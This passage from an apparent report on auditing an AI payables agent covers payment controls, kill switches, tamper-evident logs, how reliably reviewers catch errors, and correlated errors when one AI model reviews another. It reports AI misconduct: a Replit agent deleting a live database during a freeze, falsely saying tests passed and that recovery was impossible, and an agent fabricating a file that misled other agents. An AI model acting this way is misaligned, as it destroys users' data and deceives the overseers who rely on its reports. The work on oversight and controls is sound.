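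Companies themselves report more mixed results. The Association for Financial Professionals, or AFP (2026), surveyed 465 corporate professionals in January 2026. Among organisations that had experienced payments fraud in 2025, 30% recovered more than three-quarters of the money they lost, 50% recovered a smaller part and 20% recovered nothing. Those with annual revenue below $1 billion did worse, with 24% recovering nothing and another 24% recovering less than a tenth.

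One respondent to the AFP survey described a scammer who took over a supplier's mailbox, sent false invoices and asked for a change of bank details. The invoices passed every normal approval, and someone entered the new details before the treasury department could confirm them, so a suitable check came too late. The payables agent could process the invoices and enter the new details in seconds, before anyone could confirm them.

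### Accurate accounts and missing money

A late check may allow a company to correct its accounts even if it can't recover the money. Suppose the payables agent sends $500,000 to invented suppliers in March, and the company discovers this in November and recovers nothing. It can still correct its ledger before it publishes the annual accounts. If the false invoices were for cleaning, the correction might not change the year's profit, since it replaces one expense with another. A listed company would have less time, because by November it would already have published figures for at least two quarters.

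The deadline for correcting the books is the date of publication, which is the same for every error in the period, so the accountant has far longer to correct an error made in January than one made in December. The chance of recovering a payment, however, starts to shrink as soon as that payment settles, whatever the time of year.

GAO treats reliable reporting and effective operations as separate but overlapping objectives, and calls internal control the "first line of defense in safeguarding assets". A check that leads to a correct ledger but not to recovery of the assets serves reliable reporting much better than effective operations. The argument for relying on later checks is therefore strongest for financial reporting.

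### How late companies find AI errors

Surveys suggest that companies often find AI errors only after someone outside the process has relied on them. In *AI in the Audit Room*, an October article for Compliance Week, Klokner (2026) reports that internal audit is often the first to find the errors, after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. Klokner adds that most organisations have a policy on AI, but far fewer test whether the policy works.

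Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports the company's survey of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. Of the executives, 26% said internal audits had detected AI errors that had reached external audiences or board members. Hodge, also writing for Compliance Week, notes that the organisations had not caught these errors before sharing the output.

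The 26% is a share of executives, not of errors, so it does not measure how often companies catch errors in time or how many days the late discoveries took. Workiva also sells software for controlling financial reports, so it has an interest in the result. The finding mainly concerns information that companies shared, and a payments team with daily tests might do much better. Still, 84% of the executives were at least somewhat confident in AI output that no human had reviewed.

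Polished output may partly explain the delay. In Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, Workiva's chief accounting officer, Junko Swain, said that AI output often looks polished even when the data behind it is flawed, which makes errors harder to catch. For example, an accountant has little reason to recheck an invoice record when every field is neatly filled in.

After a check finds an error, stopping the agent takes more time. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people about their organisations' AI systems. Of those polled, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% expected to need longer. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% had a documented shutdown process that they tested regularly.

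Taking an hour to stop the payables agent would matter little at its normal pace. It pays out $62,500 an hour over an eight-hour day, and at a 5% error rate about $3,000 of that would be paid in error. But a company that has never tried to stop its agent may take much longer, particularly if the person who knows how is away.

Many organisations also rely on checking AI actions afterwards. In the same poll, 36% of respondents said people approved most AI actions beforehand, 26% said people reviewed selected decisions afterwards, and 11% said people stepped in only when alerted to a possible problem.

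### Holds, caps and automatic stops

The company can reduce its exposure to these delays by holding payments for a day before releasing them, capping what the agent can spend, and having software suspend the agent when too many payments fail the tests. All three are preventive controls, since they act before money leaves. The company needs controls like these because detection alone is too slow for payments.

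A one-day hold would leave time for most of the evening tests before the money goes out. The bank should hold any payment that fails a test until the accountant releases it, because a hold that expires automatically gives no protection when the accountant is ill. Suppliers would be paid a day later unless the agent started the payment a day earlier, which it usually could for an invoice due in 30 days.

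A cap works even when nobody has noticed a fault. The $350,000 allowance described earlier would stop the agent after about 70 of the 500 repeated payments. The allowance's renewal rule also limits how many days an ignored fault can continue.

Automatic stops are harder to set. Suppose the software tests each payment as it goes out and suspends the agent after three failures. At a 5% error rate, three bad payments would cost $15,000. But at the false-alarm rate assumed earlier, about eight in every 100 genuine payments would also fail, so the software would suspend an agent with no fault more than twice a day. Raising the limit to 16 failures a day would make false stops rare, but on most days the software would then miss a 5% error rate, which adds only about five failures a day. The stop would work well against a sudden, widespread fault, but the accountant would still have to find smaller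 faults by investigating individual exceptions.

A stop also needs someone in charge of it. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes Sumeet Chabria, who runs the consultancy Thoughtlinks, as saying that a kill switch nobody has tested in production "isn't a control". Chabria wants banks to rehearse who has the authority to use it, what triggers it and what happens to the work afterwards. For the payables agent, that could mean suspending its bank login on a normal working day, timing how long the payments take to stop, and having an employee pay that day's urgent bills by hand.

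## Whether the records under review can be relied on

A reviewer who reads every line of a payment list will still miss a payment that is not on it. At the company with the payables agent, a list that left out one payment in 240 would hide a material sum over a year. A wrong entry can also hide a payment. If the agent records a $40,000 payment as $4,000 and the exception report uses that figure, the report will omit the payment because $4,000 is below its $10,000 threshold. BDO's *IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)* warns that conclusions based on inaccurate or incomplete company data may be invalid even if the auditor's procedure was well designed.

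### Testing for completeness and accuracy

Paragraph .10 of the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the current US standard on audit evidence for public companies, covers information that a company produces itself, such as a payment list. The auditor must test whether the information is complete and accurate, or test the controls that keep it so. The information must also be precise and detailed enough for the auditor's purpose.

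An auditor tests whether a payment list is complete by starting from a record outside it, such as the bank statement, and checking that each payment in that record appears on the list. Starting from the list would not reveal payments it omits. The auditor tests whether the list is accurate by comparing its amounts, dates and payees with the original documents.

The company's own controls depend on their data in the same way. According to the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), an auditor who tests a control that uses a system-generated report must also test the controls over that report. For the payables agent, the auditor must therefore establish how the software compiles the list of exceptions, as well as watch the accountant clear them.

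Auditors often do not sufficiently test the accuracy and completeness of company data or similar reports. PCAOB inspectors notify audit firms of apparent deficiencies on comment forms, and about 17% of the forms from each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles cited this one.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem because, under paragraph .05, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality. If the agent copies a false invoice into the ledger, that entry will look as regular as the rest, even to an auditor who reads all 2,000 of the month's entries.

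A newer paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information, such as a supplier's invoice, that a company receives from outsiders and passes to its auditor. It applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for companies that use the calendar year it first applies to their 2026 accounts. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and then test either whether the company changed it or the controls over its handling.

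The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) allows auditors to skip separate testing if there is no more than a remote possibility that someone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. That conclusion is harder to reach when an agent with permission to edit files handles incoming invoices.

The American Institute of CPAs, the professional body for US accountants, issued a practice aid on AI in October 2026. The aid advises auditors to determine early how far a company's financial reporting relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). For example, if the warehouse began using AI to log deliveries, the delivery records would need to be reviewed again even though the payables agent had not changed.

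### What each record can prove

If the accounting software logs each event as it carries it out, and the payables agent cannot change the log, the log is good evidence that a particular login approved an invoice at 10:02 and released the payment at 10:03. The log does not show whether the goods arrived, because an invoice from an invented supplier would produce the same two entries.

Bank statements come from outside the company, and the PCAOB generally considers evidence from a knowledgeable, independent source more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone. A bank statement can prove that $5,000 left the company and, if it is detailed enough, which account received it, but not that the company owed the money. A supplier's statement can reveal an invoice that the agent ignored, though a fraudster can send a convincing fake.

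The agent's own account includes its approval notes, its answers to questions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. Auditors can reasonably treat this account much as they would an employee's answer to a question, which is never enough by itself to show that a control works.

An agent's explanation also may not describe what led to the action. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call it well established that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it acts on. They still consider that reasoning one of the best tools available for understanding an agent's decisions. An accountant might use the reasoning to decide which documents to open first.

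Even a completely accurate explanation of why an agent made a payment would not prove that the payment was valid. Suppose the agent pays a forged invoice and records that it did so because the invoice matched an order. The recorded reason is accurate, but the company has still paid a fraudster. Whether the payment was valid depends on who sent the invoice, what the company ordered and what arrived.

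Records that an agent creates can also mislead other agents. Reid and colleagues describe a mid-2025 incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. When asked to find it, another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days looking for it while people repeatedly told them there was no list.

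The payables agent could cause a similar problem if it were able to create a missing delivery record to complete a match. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling shared files with their origin, so that readers can distinguish documents an agent generated from those someone has verified.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion.

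The agent also misreported its work. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes posts in which Lemkin complained that the agent had falsely claimed its software tests had passed. Lemkin discovered the problem only when a batch-processing job failed. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and wrongly claimed that the company could not restore the database.

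The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a way to restore an application, including its database, to an earlier state. According to the software engineer Vanlightly, Lemkin tried this despite the agent's advice and recovered the data. If the payables agent made a similar false report, telling the accountant that the bank could not reverse a duplicate payment, the accountant might believe it and miss the five-day deadline for a reversal.

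When Lemkin pressed the agent for an explanation, it said it had "panicked", a word that many news reports repeated. The agent had also produced the false test results, so its explanation is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. The evidence for the failed job and the successful recovery did not depend on the agent's word.

Masad announced that Replit would separate its development databases from live ones and improve its recovery tools, according to SFist (2025). Those changes should make a deletion less likely and easier to undo, but neither would make an agent's reports more accurate. Newer models may report their work more reliably than this one did, but an auditor would need evidence that the particular agent does.

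Public information about such failures is still incomplete. *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently disclosed cybersecurity incidents involving their models. But Reid and colleagues note that incident databases mostly capture harm that is already public and rarely include the subtler failures that companies discover internally.

### Where an audit trail breaks

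Reid and colleagues published their framework for Australia's industry department in August 2026. It mainly concerns multi-agent systems, but its logging and identity measures also suit a company with only one agent.

If several copies of the payables agent share a login and one accepts a fraudulent change of bank details, the accountant cannot tell which other payments that copy made. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy a lasting identifier linked to a named person who is responsible for that copy. The company should manage agents in the same access system as its staff, and no agent should use its owner's login. If an agent takes requests from several people, the log should also record whose request the agent was carrying out.

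An old decision is difficult to investigate if the records don't show which model and prompt versions the agent used. If the vendor updates the model in June, a test in November reveals little about a payment the agent approved in March. The company should log both versions with each payment, as COSO's guidance on evidence suggests. Even then, the same model may give a different answer when given the same invoice again. An auditor learns more by rechecking the payment against the order and the delivery record than by rerunning the agent.

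Audit trails also fragment when an agent works across several systems. The mail server records the invoice's arrival, the accounting software records its approval and the bank records the payment, but nothing may connect the three entries. PwC recommends central logging and an identifier that follows the transaction through every system. It also suggests a test in which an auditor picks a transaction at random and asks the company to reconstruct it from start to finish.

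Reid and colleagues suggest logging each agent's actions, the messages it passes on, its intermediate outputs and the relevant context. They also suggest recording what an agent inferred from a message, because the error may lie in its interpretation. Even a complete log may not show which agent was at fault, because the decisive step can be hard to spot and sometimes the harm comes from several actions that were each reasonable.

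An agent that can edit its log can remove the evidence of its mistakes, and so can an administrator with the same permission. For systems that several organisations share, Reid and colleagues recommend tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes. One common method gives each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, its code no longer matches its contents. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate all the codes, so the company should copy the latest code each day to a place that neither the agent nor its administrators control.

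Reid and colleagues also recommend that each organisation sign its part of the log with a cryptographic key. They caution that a signature proves only that the signer vouched for the record, not that the action happened. Tamper-evidence also cannot reveal a payment that the log never recorded. To find one, the company has to compare the log with the bank's list of payments.

If a vendor runs the agent and keeps the logs, the auditor may have only the vendor's SOC 1 report as evidence that the logs are reliable. The PCAOB advises auditors to ask whether such a report covers the controls over the particular information they are using. If it doesn't, the auditor may need to test the company's own checks on that information.

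### One payment from invoice to bank statement

Suppose a new supplier emails the company a PDF invoice for $5,300. An employee had ordered the goods for $5,000, and the agent approves the difference as a delivery charge. The company has the evening tests and the separate register of bank details described earlier.

| Event | Record | Could an auditor accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee orders the goods | Purchase order, which the agent can read but not change | Yes, after testing its accuracy or the controls over it |
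| The warehouse receives them | Delivery record, which the agent can read but not change | Yes, after similar tests |
| The supplier sends an invoice | Original email and PDF, on a mail server where the agent cannot alter them | Yes, as evidence that someone requested $5,300, after checking how the company handles invoices |
| The agent adds the supplier | Supplier record, with bank details copied from the invoice | No, because it only repeats the invoice |
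| Finance staff telephone the supplier | Register of bank details | Yes, after testing how staff found the number and recorded the call |
| The agent accepts the extra $300 | Its note that the buyer agreed to a delivery charge | No, but the buyer's own email could support the charge |
| The agent approves and pays | Log written by the accounting software | Yes, as evidence of which login acted and when, if the agent cannot edit it |
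| The software records the payment | Ledger entry | No, because this is the record the auditor is testing |
| The bank sends the money | Bank statement | Yes, as evidence of the amount and the receiving account, and more readily if the auditor gets it directly from the bank |

The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) describes an auditor who does not separately test PDF invoices because the expenses consist of many small transactions, the risk is low and the company stores the invoices exactly as they arrive. The payables agent's invoices are also small and numerous, but an auditor would probably see a higher risk because the agent can both add a supplier and pay it. If the agent files the PDFs itself, the auditor should find out whether it can replace them.

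In another of the PCAOB's examples, a company converts a daily bank feed of customers' payments into a format its accounting software can use. Because the company has processed the data, the auditor has to test it, perhaps by comparing some of the receipts with bank statements. The evening program's list of payments needs the same testing if it passes through software that the agent can alter between the bank and the program.

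The evening tests would flag this payment because it exceeds the order. If the buyer's email shows no agreement to the extra charge, the agent's note conflicts with better evidence. Paragraph .29 requires an auditor who finds such a conflict to resolve it and consider its effect on the rest of the audit. Here, that could mean checking other invoices the agent approved with similar notes.

The agent produced the supplier record, the approval note and the ledger entry. If the invoice had been forged with a criminal's bank details, those three records would still agree with each other and with the bank statement, and only the register would contradict them.

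## Whether human reviewers catch what they are asked to catch

A register of bank details exposes a forged invoice only if someone investigates when the register and the payment do not match. Every set of controls proposed for the payables agent depends on such a reviewer, whether an accountant who clears exceptions or a finance director who compares totals. Human reviewers miss a lot of fraud by other people and many errors by AI systems, but they do much better when something points them to the problem.

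### How companies discover fraud by their own people

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys investigators every two years about frauds they have examined. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips exposed far more of these frauds than any control did.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median time before discovery |
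|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |

Automated monitoring detected fraud only slightly faster than reconciliation, after a median of 7 months. Billing schemes, which include invoices from invented suppliers, lasted a median of 14 months and cost a median of $90,000. If a company reconciles its accounts monthly and discovers a fraud in the eighth month, several earlier reconciliations probably missed it.

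About 71% of the organisations had management reviews when the fraud occurred, but reviews exposed only 13% of the frauds. These figures suggest that reviews were the first to reveal the fraud in fewer than one in five cases where an organisation had them. Some of the reviews may have covered other activities, and sometimes a tip may have arrived first.

More than half of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from suppliers. When an agent handles payments from start to finish, fewer colleagues are there to notice anything odd. A genuine supplier will still complain if its money goes to a criminal's account, but payments to an invented supplier will prompt no such complaint. ACFE also reports that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, but these signs don't help in monitoring an agent.

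Organisations with fewer than 100 employees lost a median of $126,000. The largest organisations lost almost as much, but the loss is usually a far bigger share of a small organisation's revenue. Only 41% of the small organisations had management reviews, compared with 79% of the others. Frauds that a payables agent could carry out or assist were also more common in small organisations' cases. Billing schemes appeared in 28% of these cases, compared with 18% at larger organisations, and cheque or payment tampering appeared in 18%, compared with 8%.

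Fraud victims with management reviews lost a median of $84,000, compared with $186,000 for those without. ACFE's data cannot establish that a review saves about $100,000, because every case is a fraud that somebody discovered and an examiner reported. ACFE nevertheless writes in places that controls "reduced" losses.

Suppose two companies each suffer one fraud of $20,000 and another of $200,000. The one that reviews payments discovers both, so its median recorded loss is $110,000. The other discovers only the larger fraud, so its median is $200,000. The reviews appear to have cut losses by almost half, although each company lost $220,000. Companies that review payments carefully probably have other good controls too, which could explain part of the difference.

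### What inspectors found about managers' reviews

The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) followed three years in which inspectors kept finding weak audits of internal control. In one group of 309 audits, inspectors found that 46 (15%) had too little evidence to support the auditor's opinion on the company's controls, and another 16% had less serious problems with the testing of controls. Some teams had relied heavily on managers' reviews without considering whether those reviews addressed the risks.

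Since a manager's sign-off alone is weak evidence, the staff told auditors to examine three things:

- **The threshold.** A threshold set too high lets smaller errors add up to a material sum, as with the finance director's budget review. A review designed to find errors is also generally more precise than one that merely explains differences.
- **The follow-up.** The auditor needs evidence of how the manager investigated each significant difference, what the manager concluded and whether anyone corrected the problem.
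- **The data.** Inspectors found teams that had tested a review without testing the system reports behind it, including the logic of the queries that extracted the data.

In the staff's example, the controllers of four branches compare monthly expenses with the forecast and the previous year, then discuss large differences with the chief financial officer. The auditor repeats the comparison for selected months and checks whether the controllers investigated the same differences. The auditor also observes some of the meetings or reads summaries of them.

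The PCAOB staff also described an audit team that accepted a review as an effective compensating control even though the review had already failed the precision test by missing an error larger than the team's own materiality threshold.

Similar problems appear in the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Some audit teams had not examined what managers did to judge whether assumptions were reasonable. Others, particularly those auditing smaller companies, had not tested any control over the risk that one person could both prepare and post journal entries without approval. In another case, the team had not noticed that the compensating controls did not cover all the risks the original control addressed.

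Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. For 2025, Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives a combined rate of 8% for the four largest firms, down from 20% a year earlier. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

Better auditing may not fully explain the drop. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and suggests that a weakened regulator may have become more lenient. It acknowledges that this is speculation, since the inspection process is confidential.

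These rates cover every kind of serious audit deficiency. BDO's mainly concerned revenue, goodwill and long-lived assets, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Inspectors also choose many of the audits because they look risky. The findings concern the auditors' work, so they do not measure how many errors managers missed. A manager may review payments very well even if the auditor fails to gather evidence of it. But a clean audit opinion does not necessarily mean that anyone has measured how well a company's reviewers perform.

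### Experiments on people checking AI output

Experiments, unlike inspections, can measure how often reviewers miss errors, because the researchers know where the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that caused the automatic checks to fail in two others, with a comment explaining the problem, and made an error that passed the checks in the remaining two. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent before accepting its work.

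| When participants met a hidden error | Errors they fixed |
|---|---|
| All cases | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| First round of tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round, after seeing their first results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Immediately after a task with a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After a visible failure and then a correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Participants readily identified the errors that made the checks fail, but in 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The accountant's confidence in a batch of payments may therefore be a poor guide to whether the batch is sound.

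Seeing their earlier results seems to have helped participants, but everyone received this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The effect of a visible failure wore off quickly. Only six people contributed to the 9% figure, so the true rate could be quite different, but the pattern is plausible. An accountant who catches a false invoice may examine the next one closely and then relax after a run of good ones.

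Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results fit the AS 2201 requirement that a reviewer be competent, and suggest that knowledge of purchasing would help the accountant more than familiarity with AI. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the error, so requiring reviewers to spend ten minutes on each item would not necessarily produce the same result.

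The participants were mostly programmers of intermediate ability, not accountants. They fixed 75% of the hidden errors in a task that involved reconciling a member's charges, refunds and cancellations, but only 8% in the hardest task. The billing result is encouraging for payments work, although it comes from a single task.

The experiment was easier than real reviewing in one respect, because two-thirds of the agent's work was faulty, while an accountant might see one bad payment in a hundred. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment in which people sort images of white blood cells, examines the prevalence effect, a well-documented tendency to answer "no" more readily and miss more targets when targets are rare. Reviewers who see the same mix of cases can develop the same bias, so a second reviewer may not correct the first one's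 mistakes.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to accounting work. Sixteen participants, four of them financial analytics professionals, each completed two financial spreadsheet tasks. In one task the agent delivered a finished spreadsheet. In the other it paused after each important step, explained what it had done and let the participant correct it. With the step-by-step version, participants found an average of 2.12 issues per session and met 53% of the task requirements, compared with 1.75 issues and 50% with the finished spreadsheet.

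Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in an agent's work as it happens, and that better review afterwards is not enough. Participants explained the agent's work in more detail after following its steps. But the differences in issues found and requirements met are small for a group of 16, and the software had flagged some of those issues. One participant also said that they trusted the step-by-step agent more, which made thorough checking feel less necessary.

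*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports on three user studies, which found that people reading a long record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that gives its accountant a better dashboard could likewise get quicker approvals and the same number of missed errors.

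*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so they must supervise agents while they work. The argument is strongest where the reviewer has only the agent's output. In payables, though, the accountant can compare a payment with the order, the delivery record and the register, none of which the agent wrote. Watching the agent make 2,000 payments a month would also use up most of the time the company hoped to save.

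It is uncertain how far these results apply to accountants. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the research on oversight as mostly conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, reports two experiments on auditors' reliance on AI-generated information and their confidence in it. Holmstrom and Peters propose two more in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* and predict that automation will reduce auditors' motivation and therefore the quality of their judgment. Neither project measures how many of an agent's errors an auditor catches.

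### How many payments a reviewer has to check

Even a perfect reviewer cannot find an error in a payment they never see. If a proportion *p* of payments is wrong and the reviewer checks *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one error is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The table applies this formula to an error rate of 1%. The third column assumes that the reviewer recognises 39% of the errors they see, as in the programming experiment. The last column assumes that the reviewer misses nothing, and gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, when a sample contains no errors.

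| Payments checked | Chance the sample includes an error | Chance the reviewer notices one | Error rate still plausible after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 9% | 11% |
| 60 | 45% | 21% | 5% |
| 299 | 95% | 69% | 1% |

An accountant who checks 25 payments and finds nothing wrong therefore cannot rule out that one payment in ten is bad. A perfect reviewer would need to check 299, which would take about 15 hours at three minutes each. The fallible reviewer would need to check 767, which would take more than 38 hours, to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one error. These figures assume that the payments are drawn from a very large total. For one month's 2,000 payments, a perfect reviewer would need to check 277 instead of 299.

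Random samples are particularly poor at finding rare, large errors. Suppose one of the month's 2,000 payments is $500,000 sent to a criminal. That payment alone equals the company's materiality threshold, but a random sample of 299 has only a 15% chance of including it. If the accountant instead checks all 200 payments above $10,000, the fraudulent one is certain to be among them, and the work takes a third less time.

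Auditors can also select dollars rather than payments. If they choose every 50,000th dollar of the month's $10 million, they will make 200 selections and will select every payment of $50,000 or more. A false invoice for $4,000 has only an 8% chance of being selected, so this method is not much use against small frauds.

To find small frauds, the accountant should check payments with features that fraud requires or tends to produce, such as a new supplier, changed bank details or an amount just below a limit. If the agent handles about two new suppliers or changes of bank details a day, checking all of them would take roughly two hours a month. These checks reveal little about the other payments, so the company still needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

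### What rules and exception reports can take over

The evening tests avoid much of this sampling problem because they cover every payment and leave the accountant only the failures to review. The coding experiment offers some support for this approach, since its participants missed most of the hidden errors but readily identified those that made a check fail. A good exception report similarly makes hidden payment errors visible.

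The failed checks in the experiment came with an explanation, so the wording of the report matters. With only "Payment 1187 failed test 3" to go on, the accountant has to work out what went wrong. A more useful report would show that the agent paid an account ending in 4417, while the register lists one ending in 9032 for that supplier, and link to both records.

False alarms make real exceptions harder to spot. In the earlier example, nine false payments reach the accountant along with about 160 genuine ones, so only about one in 19 is false. The coding experiment had no false alarms of this kind. If the accountant recognised only 39% of the false payments, five or six would get through each month, costing about $330,000 a year. That loss is below materiality but still large for a company that checks every payment.

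A more basic limit is that a rule finds only what somebody wrote it to find. Suppose a supplier's contract promises a 10% discount once the year's purchases pass $200,000, but the purchase orders show the full price and the agent pays it all year. Each payment matches an order and a delivery, goes to the right account and stays within the order's value, so it passes all four evening tests. Someone who knows the contract might notice the overpayment in a random sample.

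Misreadings and errors of judgment may matter more as agents improve. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests how well agents build financial spreadsheets. Among 12 agents based on Claude and GPT models, 85% of the faulty attempts resulted from misreading or a lack of professional judgment, and only 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For eight agents based on other models, the figures were 52% and 47%. The Claude and GPT agents, which were stronger, made far fewer construction errors but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment. Fixed rules are much better suited to checking arithmetic and matching than judgment, which is one reason a company might consider a second AI system as a reviewer.

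*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, and compares reviewing only AI-flagged cases with combining flags and ordinary review. When the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone. With the combined method, 25 reached it even when the AI flagged only 60% of those errors, because ordinary review could also find types of error that the AI could not detect. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the same reasoning supports reviewing a random sample of payments that passed every test.

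In the same simulation, when reviewers successfully corrected all flagged errors instead of 60% of them, the number of jurisdictions reaching the target rose from 17 to 21 with flagged cases alone, and from 24 to 27 with the combined method. Better flags had about the same effect, so improving how well people handle exceptions may help as much as improving the software that finds them.

The company can measure how well its accountant catches errors by planting some. Each month, someone else could add 20 false payments to the exception list, with realistic documents but no actual transfer of money, and count how many the accountant catches. If the accountant catches 15, the estimated rate is 75%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%. After three months at the same rate, the range would narrow to 62% to 85%.

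Planted errors would also raise the share of real or realistic problems on the list from about 5% to 15%, which might weaken the prevalence effect. Telling the accountant the results each month would provide the kind of feedback that preceded the improvement in the coding experiment. The company would have to remove the planted items before they reached the ledger and vary them enough that the accountant could not learn to recognise them. An auditor could then examine a record of what the accountant caught and missed.

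## Whether a second AI system can be the independent reviewer

At three minutes each, an accountant would need 100 hours to check the 2,000 payments the payables agent makes in a month. A second AI system could read all of them, along with the invoices, emails and contracts behind them, about as fast as the agent makes them, so it could finish before the money leaves. It could also look for errors that no fixed rule describes, such as the contract discount that the agent missed all year in the earlier example.

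In the COSO guidance, Emett lists "multi-model validation", which means comparing AI output with the result from an independent AI model or a fixed benchmark calculation, among the methods companies use to check AI output. The other methods are human review, tests on prepared cases, monitoring for unusual output and validation by an outside party. How much a second model adds depends on how independent it is.

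### A reviewer with the same blind spots

KPMG warns that a single flaw in a shared AI model, which it calls the "brain", can affect every agent that uses the model. In a human team, different perspectives act as a natural check.

Suppose 20 of the month's 2,000 payments are wrong. A reviewer that misses 10% of the errors leaves two. A reviewer that tends to miss the same errors as the payables agent might miss 80% and leave 16. At $5,000 each, the remaining errors total $120,000 a year with the first reviewer and $960,000, nearly twice materiality, with the second.

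The company needs to know how many of the errors that the payables agent lets through the reviewer would catch. A reviewer might catch 90% of the errors that a tester invents but only 20% of those that get past the agent, because the agent has already filtered out the errors that this kind of model catches easily.

KPMG adds that agents may rationalise another agent's inaccurate output, or rely on it because checking it is outside their task. The company can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer no task other than checking, and by giving it the original invoice, order and contract instead of the agent's notes. Giving the reviewer a separate login and separate instructions does not give it a different model from the agent it checks.

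The obvious way to make an AI reviewer more independent is to use a different model from the one that did the work. KPMG suggests asking whether the agent that coordinates a workflow can choose the model for each task. If it can, it might assign the same model to both the work and the review.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same developer chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A company that buys the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects.

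*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own. Nine judges marked answers without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. The preference for similar models remained after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy.

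A payment reviewer usually has only two answers, accept or reject, so two models that are both wrong will always agree. What matters is how often both accept something false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this as:

**Share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

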